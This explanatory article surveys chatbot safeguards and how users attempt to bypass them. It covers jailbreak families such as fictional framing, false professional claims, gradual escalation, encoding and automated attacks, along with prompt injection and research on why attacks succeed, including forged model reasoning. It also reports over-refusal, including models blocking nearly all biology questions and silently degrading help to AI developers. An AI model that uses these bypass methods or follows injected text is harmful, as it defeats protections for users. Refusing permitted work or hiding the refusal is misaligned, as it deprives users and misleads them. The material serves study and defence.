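# Users' attempts to bypass chatbot safeguards, and how chatbot failures are interpreted

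## What are a chatbot's safeguards, and in what ways can it fail?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model, a very large neural network trained on text. Developers do not want their chatbots to help with every request, so they add refusal training, filters, account monitoring and usage rules as safeguards. Some users bypass these safeguards, which also block some users who mean no harm. Chatbots also occasionally state something false in the same tone they use for true statements.

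### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model learns to do this in pretraining, when its developer has it predict enormous amounts of text and adjusts it after each error. Anthropic pretrained Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on text from the public web, other public and private datasets, and the output of other models, according to its *System Card* (2026), the long safety document that accompanies a new model.

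A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it might answer it or write five more questions in the style of an exam paper. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. People and automated graders score its answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. The model also learns to refuse certain requests at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company also trains its models to work through a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and credits this reasoning with making them better at following its policies and resisting attempts to bypass them.

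A chatbot's safety depends a good deal on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. Anthropic put harmful requests in seven languages to Fable 5.1 and measured how often its answers gave no help with the harm. The share was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. This means that about one harmful request in nineteen got some help without the instructions, compared with about one in two hundred with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from zero to 0.34%. But other companies build products on the same model and write their own instructions, so a model can be noticeably safer in one product than in another.

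### The layers of safeguard

Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses things. Anthropic's blog post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth".

A request first goes through an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that sorts text into categories and blocks what falls into the harmful ones. BlueDot Impact's *Input/output filtering* points out that a classifier works when someone asks a question, whereas safety training happens before the public uses the model. The British government's chatbot has a simple version, which its developers describe in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* as an extra call to a language model that compares the user's text with a set of rules. One rule might cover whether the user is trying to expose the hidden prompt.

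Checking every message carefully is expensive for a service with millions of users, so the large developers run a simple check on everything and look closely only at what it flags. For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs a probe over all of Fable 5.1's traffic. The probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, and sends anything related to hacking to a full classifier. OpenAI has a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the answer breaks the rules. These layers do not always run in strict order, since some checks run while the model is already writing its reply. OpenAI can pause an answer partway through while a check finishes.

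A flagged request may still get an answer. On most of its products, Anthropic passes flagged Fable 5.1 requests to an older, less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic can also add instructions to the system prompt when a user seems to want spam or malware, a technique that its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists under "response steering".

If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse it. It learns to refuse during post-training, and OpenAI trains this behavior separately from its classifiers so that a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter standard for refusing, which it switches on for accounts that look risky.

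An output classifier then checks what the model has written. GOV.UK Chat screens its answers for personal information, illegal advice and political rhetoric. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a monitor checks the text and images that go in, and then the finished picture before the user sees it. Checking inputs and outputs separately can miss a harmful reply that looks innocent until it is read alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences, therefore uses classifiers that judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

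Account monitoring covers more than a single conversation. Anthropic summarises interactions and then examines the summaries together, which can reveal activity, such as an automated influence campaign, that seems harmless message by message. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, or ban it. When another company's product uses OpenAI's models, OpenAI can block an individual user of that product by an identifier, and under OpenAI's *Safety checks* the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI concedes that acting against accounts is imprecise and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

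The last layer is the usage rules, which state what the developer forbids. The rules don't block anything by themselves, but the developer uses them as the standard for training and testing the other layers and as grounds for closing an account.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot to do something its safeguards should stop. Typically, the user adds text around a forbidden request, and the model answers when it would otherwise have refused. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, sometimes in unrelated fields, from narrow ones, which unlock only one or a few. The difference has practical consequences, as when a dispute over how serious one bypass was took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

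Developers do not all define "jailbreak" the same way. OpenAI uses it for prompts that get past the model's refusal training, while Anthropic uses it for any technique that bypasses the safeguards, including classifiers. The main jailbreak scores in OpenAI's system card come from attacks on the model without the classifiers that protect the product, so a jailbreak that counts as a success in those scores might well fail on the live service.

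Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, defines jailbreaking as a goal, getting around the model's safety features, and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others. In its example, a candidate hides instructions in a résumé, and a chatbot that screens job applications follows them and passes the candidate. The recruiter has asked for nothing improper, and the chatbot has revealed no dangerous information.

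Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the instructions arrive in material that the chatbot reads. OpenAI also describes direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is close to an ordinary jailbreak. The indirect form deserves separate treatment because the user is the victim. If a chatbot can read email, browse and make purchases, an attack can lead to stolen data and unauthorised payments.

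### Three failures

A chatbot fails most plainly when it answers a harmful request, which can happen without a jailbreak. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give a requested injection dose, but then gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and flagged many of them for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might disagree with that grading. Every count of failures depends on where harmful help is taken to begin, which is partly a policy decision.

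The opposite mistake is over-refusal, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. People who wanted help with a lab result, a symptom or their biology homework got an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in August. The company had accepted the frustration because a malicious user can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and because the alternative was to delay the whole model's release by weeks or months. It uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless.

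A wider safety margin blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards running. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. A better classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, but with any given classifier, the developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones.

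Published over-refusal rates can also mislead. In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.59% of harmless requests on claude.ai, although it had launched with nearly all of biology blocked. The tests ran without the production classifiers, which did the blocking. Users could see those blocks. Another safeguard made Fable 5 less effective for people developing frontier language models and, as first designed, gave them no notice, according to Anthropic's account, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Without notice, users have no way to tell such a safeguard from ordinary poor performance.

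The remaining failure is the hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a voter who asks for the registration deadline might get the one from the last election. In 2024, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated election information. Fable 5.1's training text ends in June 2026, so it has no record of a deadline that changed in July unless it looks it up. Because it has learned to produce likely text, it can give a plausible but wrong date instead. This can happen without any attack, and the classifiers do not catch it because they look for harmful content, which they do not take to include a wrong date.

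OpenAI measures hallucination using past conversations in which users flagged a factual error. It checks whether a new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. Because the conversations were chosen for containing flagged errors, the test can compare models but can't show how often they make errors in everyday use.

### Misuse, defect or inherent limit

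People who argue over such failures attribute them to misuse, a defect or an inherent limit. In cases of misuse, the fault lies with a user who set out to do something forbidden or used the chatbot against its terms. A defect is a shortcoming that the maker could and should have avoided, and for which the maker can be legally liable. An inherent limit follows from how present models work, and no known fix removes it entirely.

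In one case from Anthropic's testing for violent extremism, a simulated user asked the model to speak as an extremist and presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The model underneath Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely to comply than its predecessor. A real user could make the same request and post the result as propaganda.

This can be called misuse, because the user lied about the purpose and broke the usage rules, and Anthropic can warn the user or close the account. It can equally well be called a defect for the developer's engineers to fix. The previous model resisted the same framing somewhat better, so at least part of the failure was avoidable, and Anthropic lists the model's trouble holding to a safety judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement. The claude.ai system prompt already reduces the problem.

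CNAS argues that safeguards have an inherent limit because a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, so it can only approximate the boundary between them. Better examples improve the approximation, but the model will always get some requests wrong. Anthropic also thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If this is right, punishing one user or fixing one vulnerability leaves others open, and the people who decide where to deploy the model have to act, since they also decide what it is allowed to do there and what will prevent harm if a safeguard fails.

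These readings can all be true at once, because a particular weakness may be avoidable even if weaknesses in general are not. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains all three: the company bans abusive accounts, has a process for quickly fixing weaknesses that testers report, and describes jailbreaks as "endemic" to AI models. But the readings imply different work for different people. A developer that bans the user and leaves the model unchanged has in effect treated the event as misuse, however it describes the event.

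The same holds for the voter with the wrong deadline. Perhaps the voter should have checked, or Anthropic should have made Claude look up the date, or no model can give dates reliable enough to use without checking. In 2024, Anthropic added a banner that pointed people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote, leaving voters to do the checking.

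## Who tries to get round the safeguards, and by what means?

Trying to bypass a chatbot's safeguards takes no special equipment, and a sizeable minority of regular users have done it. Researchers know most about the hobbyists who post jailbreaks online, because they can study the posts. They know less about users who reword a question after a refusal, and least about criminals. The most detailed studies cover the first year or so of ChatGPT. Developers have since replaced those models, so the studies now mainly show how the practice began.

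### The first jailbreakers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon began posting screenshots of answers it was supposed to withhold. For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski conducted interviews in December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who had tried to get such answers. They started with the most active posters and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included a penetration tester, a game designer, several academics and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked the models in their own time, and most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt.

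Inie and colleagues catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques from nearly 27 hours of recorded interviews. They used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from interviews instead of testing a hypothesis, so the catalogue shows how varied the attempts were but not how common each kind was. They call the activity red-teaming, which usually means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. They chose the term partly because the interviewees shared their results openly and said they meant no harm, though they acknowledge that anyone who had committed a crime was unlikely to confess it to them.

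For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared since December 2022 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels that users or websites had given them. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and nearly 79% of those accounts posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for over 100 days, and the most prolific of them shared 36 in about eight months.

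The study also reports 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers counted the small edits separating each pair of prompts, linked pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared them over six weeks. The 11 larger clusters lasted much longer and involved 24 accounts on average. So people copied and altered a few prompts that they thought worked many times, while most prompts disappeared quickly. The count is probably low, since some Discord users asked others to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection.

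Shen and colleagues then tried prompts from the larger clusters on six models, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. With a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 gave a real answer 69% of the time on average. Without one, it still answered 41% of the time, because the restricted areas included legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway. The best prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than one time in ten, but rewording the most effective ones restored much of their success.

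Shared prompts show little about how people come up with them. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or lower out of ten, and half rated it higher. Within each half, some could use ChatGPT to help draft their prompts and the others had to work alone. Everyone could try as often as they liked, and the researchers scored GPT-3.5's answers by how detailed they were.

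Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking, which never worked. Neither did the small changes that 21 of them tried next. Many novices then invented their own ways to disguise the request, which were more varied than those of the self-rated experts, most of whom imitated prompts they already knew. Yu and colleagues concluded that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. Beginners could succeed, but the experts tended to do so more often and to get more detailed answers, and some novices failed every time. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. The experiment shows how easily the safeguards could be bypassed at the time, but it had one task and one model, now long out of date, so it can't show what a novice would manage today.

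### How common are attempts now?

Everyone in that experiment was trying to jailbreak because the researchers had asked them to. To find out how many users do it unprompted, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. They expected that many people who jailbreak would not recognise the word, so they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had ever tried to make it produce what it had refused.

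In a survey from June and July 2024, 231 people, about a quarter of the sample, said they had tried to get an answer after a chatbot refused to give it. Only 351 had ever met a refusal, so about two-thirds of those who did tried at least once to get round it. If that pattern holds, the number of attempts depends heavily on how often a chatbot refuses, and a developer that blocks more harmless requests will see more attempts from harmless people. The survey relies on what people remembered and chose to admit, and it doesn't distinguish people who asked again once from people who spent an evening trying.

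Chat logs don't depend on users' memories, but they don't record what users intended. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations from public collections and classed about 5% as attempted or successful jailbreaks, using software that scores toxic language. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's words scored above a threshold, and as a success if the chatbot's words did too. This method can count an insult as a jailbreak attempt and miss a polite request for help poisoning someone. Some of the data also came from events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants were supposed to attack the models.

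The figure varies widely by source. WildChat, one of the collections in that analysis, consists of conversations that people agreed to share in return for using a chatbot on a public website. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a later, larger release, from which the publishers removed 1.54 million conversations as toxic and kept 3.20 million. That is about a third of the total, compared with 5% in the other study, though neither figure is a rate of bypass attempts.

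Creo and colleagues show more convincingly that the flagged conversations differed very little in style from the rest, on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. The flagged conversations also did not become more complex over the period for which the researchers had dates. Shen and colleagues had found that jailbreak prompts were about one and a half times as long as other prompts. The two results are compatible, because people polish prompts before posting them for others to use, whereas the logs also contain prompts typed on impulse.

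Membership of Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks gives a rough idea of interest over time, though many members may only have been reading. The forum had about 13,000 members in 2023, and *Dark LLMs* (2025) put it at roughly 141,000 by May 2025. In December 2025 Reddit banned the forum for breaking its rules, as PiunikaWeb (2025) reported, and the social network X announced terms that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. These bans make the activity harder to count but may not reduce it. Even before the bans, 43% of the jailbreaks tracked by *PrompTrend* (2025) had first appeared on Discord, much of which is closed to outsiders. A busy forum can still produce few working jailbreaks. In that study's tests, prompts from Discord worked 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%.

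Developers have the best records, but they mostly publish information about the users they catch. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. That number covers one developer and one kind of misuse, and it depends on how well the company detects offenders. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that both hobbyists and criminals still try to get round safeguards, but it doesn't show what share of current users do.

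### Why people do it

Curiosity and entertainment are the best-documented motives. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, which allowed more than one answer, 129 people said they wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. The first two reasons amount to playing with a new technology, but "specific information" could be anything from a medical fact to instructions for a crime.

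The interviews by Inie and colleagues give details about motives that the survey options leave out. One person described losing an hour or two to an idea that had started as idle curiosity, and another challenged friends and family to get the model to suggest crimes. When asked about purpose, one interviewee replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Others were worried about the technology and wanted to show the public that developers did not have it under control. Some hoped for a job or an audience. The study included only 28 enthusiasts, so it can't establish how common each motive is.

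A more recent motive is to expose other people's misuse of a model. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses social media users who suspect that an account is run by a language model and try to make it break its instructions and reveal itself. The paper's main example is an unverified screenshot of an account spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine.

Annoyance at over-refusal is a plausible motive for bypass attempts, but it has been measured only indirectly. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 599 people that refusals satisfied users less than false answers did, even though users rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The chatbot refused for lack of knowledge, however, and people may react differently when a chatbot treats their question as dangerous. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*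 (2026), which examined emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, the user either escalated or stopped. Neither study counted how many annoyed users then tried to bypass the safeguards. One person in Grosse and Ebert's survey described this motive, saying the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

Researchers have measured the demand for sexual and violent fiction, but not users' attempts to bypass safeguards to get it. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations from WildChat and found that over a third involved generating fiction. Heavy users accounted for much of this fiction, and some users asked for variations on the same story for months. Fanfiction and erotica were especially popular. Such users could plausibly run into a safeguard,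 and another of Grosse and Ebert's respondents mentioned a gory scene in a book. But the study does not establish how many users met a refusal, or what they did next.

Evidence about crime comes mainly from the developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored hackers, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and fraudsters with a network of fake dating apps. According to Anthropic, the most capable of them test its safeguards continuously. The company selected these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

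The 832 banned accounts give a less selective picture of one kind of crime. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the data, says that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools. A ban shows that someone broke the rules, but not whether they had to get past a safeguard first. Malware is made of ordinary programming tasks, many of which a model may help with when asked plainly. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) does report deliberate evasion, describing hackers who tried to wear down Claude's safeguards by prompting it repeatedly.

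Distress is the least measured motive, and it may not be a motive at all. A person in crisis may keep talking to a chatbot after it recommends a helpline because that feels easier than calling. Researchers have simulated such conversations, but simulations can only show how chatbots respond, not how many people do this or whether any of them think of the recommendation as a safeguard.

### The families of approach

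People with these different motives use much the same methods. Researchers group these methods under various names, but a few types appear in nearly every list. Most of these types exploit the tension between a model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse.

The most popular method is fictional framing, in which the user places the request inside a story or has the chatbot play a character, often an imaginary AI system with no restrictions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the conversations from a red-teaming challenge and found impersonation and fiction in 696 of them (51%). Such prompts are hard to filter because many people ask chatbots for role-play without trying to bypass safeguards. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories.

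A user can also claim a profession or purpose that would make the request acceptable, such as research, teaching or safety testing. Some of the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment devised requests in which the answer was supposed to protect somebody, and everyone who did this succeeded at least once. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which related appeals to emotion, authority or logic made jailbreaks more successful, and sometimes the effect was greater against stronger models.

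In gradual escalation, a user starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps over a conversation. One of Yu and colleagues' participants suggested this after the experiment, but when the team tried it on the models of the time, it failed halfway. Researchers have since become concerned enough about it to build detectors specifically for long conversations.

A user might disguise the wording of a request by translating it into a language that the safety training covered poorly, putting it in code, or turning it into verse. In the red-teaming challenge, encoding and similar tricks had the lowest success rate of any family of techniques, at 9.4%. The most successful family reached only 17.2%, and some participants succeeded by simply asking directly.

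Another approach is to split a task into parts that each look innocent and combine the answers afterwards. A safeguard that checks one message at a time can easily miss this, which is one reason developers also monitor accounts.

Finally, people can automate their attempts. One language model writes an attempt, a second answers it, and the first revises the wording until something gets through. Yu and colleagues built an early system of this kind and ran it on 766 prompts that had failed in their experiment, after which 729 worked. But Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) left automated attacks out of *JailbreaksOverTime*, their study of jailbreak detection, because they considered them less common, costlier and more demanding than handwritten ones. They were judging data from 2023, and language models have since become much better at this work.

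People often combine these families, and particular versions go out of date quickly. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of jailbreaks missed 0.2% at first and 5.5% within nine months. Interviewees in Inie and colleagues' study also noticed that their prompts might work one day and fail the next, although the general idea behind a prompt lasted longer.

### Where does an attempt begin?

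People also use several of these methods in ordinary conversation when they feel misunderstood, such as explaining why they are asking, giving an example or rephrasing the question. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition, which differs between studies. Yu and colleagues require an intent to get past the developer's restrictions. Grosse and Ebert include any attempt to overcome a built-in limit. Creo and colleagues disregard intent and consider only the language in the conversation.

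A novelist whose chatbot declines to write a murder scene might explain that it is for a thriller and ask again. Grosse and Ebert would count her among those trying to get round the safeguards, but she has hidden nothing, and if the developer's rules allow violent fiction, her second request corrects a mistaken refusal. She probably wouldn't call this jailbreaking. Only two of the 28 enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed used that word for what they did, and Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may fit most of their respondents better. That description suits people who were playing more than it suits the novelist, who just wanted her scene.

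A nurse who is refused an answer about a dangerous dose would naturally reply that they are a nurse, which is relevant and true. A person with bad intentions might say the same thing, possibly in the same words. The chatbot usually can't check the claim, so any rule for handling it will treat both people alike.

Researchers have started to build this overlap into their tests. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates people with harmless purposes who are refused and then rephrase, explain themselves or move to a related topic. In one example, a user who is refused help with persuasion techniques asks about rhetoric instead. A moderator who saw only those two messages could easily mistake the second for a disguised version of the first. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) tests a detector on 14,038 conversations, including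 harmless ones written to resemble gradual escalation, with changes of topic and increasingly complex requests. The researchers needed these to measure how often the detector would flag innocent users.

People in crisis fit the idea of an attempt to bypass safeguards least well. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests chatbots with a simulated user who turns down a suggestion to seek help and says they would rather keep talking. The user repeats this in different words up to ten times, or until the chatbot no longer recommends help, and then changes the subject to medieval history. The user never disguises a request or asks for anything forbidden, yet if the chatbot stops recommending help, the safeguard has failed just as it would in a jailbreak. Calling that misuse would be strange, and it is much more natural to ask whether the developer could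 have built a chatbot that kept recommending help for longer. The lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, also concerns who is responsible when a vulnerable user gets past a safeguard.

Misuse is easiest to establish when a user knew the rule and concealed the purpose. A single rephrased question is not evidence of either, but twenty versions of the same request, with the user claiming a different profession in each, are much better evidence.

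## Why do some attempts work, and could safeguards be made unbreakable?

Someone who sends twenty versions of a refused request will sometimes get a different response to one of them. Researchers have proposed several causes, some of which look like defects that better training could repair. Other researchers have tried to prove that some weakness will remain whatever developers do. But a weakness that exists in principle may still take far more resources to find than most people have.

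### Competing aims and uneven coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why some attempts work, which later researchers still use as a starting point. The first is that the aims of a chatbot's training can conflict. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a request that sets them against each other, for example by adding harmless-looking demands about the form of the answer that leave little room for a normal refusal. The model has learned to comply with harmless demands, and once it has begun cooperatively, a sudden refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text.

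Wei and colleagues tested this by altering their attacks. On GPT-4, an attack that dictated how the answer should open got answers to seven of 32 harmful requests, but only two when the researchers substituted a neutral opening. Another attack, which forbade the usual language of refusal, worked on eight requests, but on none after they reversed its rules. The extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the results, although 32 requests is a small sample.

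The other cause is uneven coverage. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it has never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues put their requests into a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was capable enough to read the encoding, and it answered about a third. A weak classifier can't block such requests if it can't read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

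They could confirm this only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish how they trained these models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

If the hypothesis is right, developers can close particular gaps in coverage, but attackers can exploit others. Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, resisted every role-play attack in the study, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. Conflicts between aims are harder to remove. A developer can give refusal more weight, but Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless request when it came inside a role-play.

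### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. A version of Meta's Llama 2 without this training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers began its answers with a short refusal phrase and let the model continue, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%. A model that has started to refuse will usually keep refusing, because that is how such text normally continues.

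This gives training a shortcut. The probability that a model responds to a request x with a harmful answer h, made up of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one, multiplied by the probability that it continues once started. Training can make the overall probability tiny by reducing the first while barely changing the second. If something other than the model supplies the opening, only the second probability matters. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained version of Llama 2 went on to give harmful content in 42% of cases.

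Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When the developer instead grades answers the model has produced, nearly all of them already open with a refusal, so there is rarely any harmful text later in the answer to penalise.

Qi and colleagues added the missing examples by training the model further on 256 artificial answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, alongside ordinary harmless answers. The attack's success rate fell from 42% to 2.8%, and the model's general quality dropped only slightly. The success rate of another attack, in which software searches for text to add to the request, fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

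Later work also suggests that this weakness is avoidable. On average across three models, the training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state differs more clearly between harmful and harmless answers as the answer gets longer. This difference is hard to detect from the answer's tokens, but it shows up when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn. Developers could use it to stop an answer that had started badly. Shallow refusal training is therefore plausibly a defect, though repairing it has so far reduced some attacks without ending them.

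### Mistaking a style for a speaker

A chatbot receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages it opens and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Labels mark where each part came from and so how much authority it should have. For instance, a chatbot should use the information on a web page but not follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely more on the style of a passage than on its label.

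The researchers measured this with a probe of the model's activations, trained on identical passages under different labels so that it could learn only the labels' effect. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, where it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with the labels removed and 85% with everything labelled as the user's words. The model represented the passage as its own reasoning because it was written like reasoning.

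A user can exploit this by including text that resembles the model's reasoning and concludes that the request is acceptable. In tests on six models, the newest from the GPT-5 family, such forgeries worked about 60% of the time on requests the models otherwise almost always refused. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since forgeries that justified the answer with an irrelevant fact about the user did nearly as well as plausible ones. But when Ye and colleagues reworded the forgeries to keep the argument without the style of the model's reasoning, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

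That comparison is strong evidence that style was a cause, since the meaning stayed roughly the same. But style was not the only cause, because one attempt in ten still worked. In role confusion, the model fails to identify the text as the user's, whereas with competing aims it weighs the user's request wrongly against its rules.

The same confusion helps explain indirect prompt injection. In 1,000 attempts to make a chatbot leak a file through instructions hidden in a web page, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues think that developers train models to recognise known attacks without removing the underlying confusion. Nobody has yet shown that training or a different design could remove it, so it is too early to say whether the confusion is a defect or an inherent limit.

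### Can anyone prove that a model will always have a weakness?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, on certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any behaviour that training has made rare without removing it. They assume that a function B scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They then treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

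P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt, which can be tiny but must be greater than zero. The theorem also requires the bad part's average score to stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than a fixed amount β, however long the text already is.

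Write B_P(s) for the average score of the model's next sentence after a prompt s. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt s* with

B_P(s*) < γ + ε

and a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In other words, the right prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The proof rests on how a prompt changes the odds between the two parts. Before the prompt, the odds in favour of the bad part are α/(1 − α). Afterwards they are

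α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each sentence that is typical of the bad part multiplies the odds by about e^β, so enough of them will overcome any starting odds.

The number of sentences can be small. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. If the values are 18 and 5, the bad part's starting weight, α, is about one in 66 million, yet with ε at 0.1 the formula gives fewer than five sentences. Making the bad part a hundred times rarer would add less than one sentence to that number.

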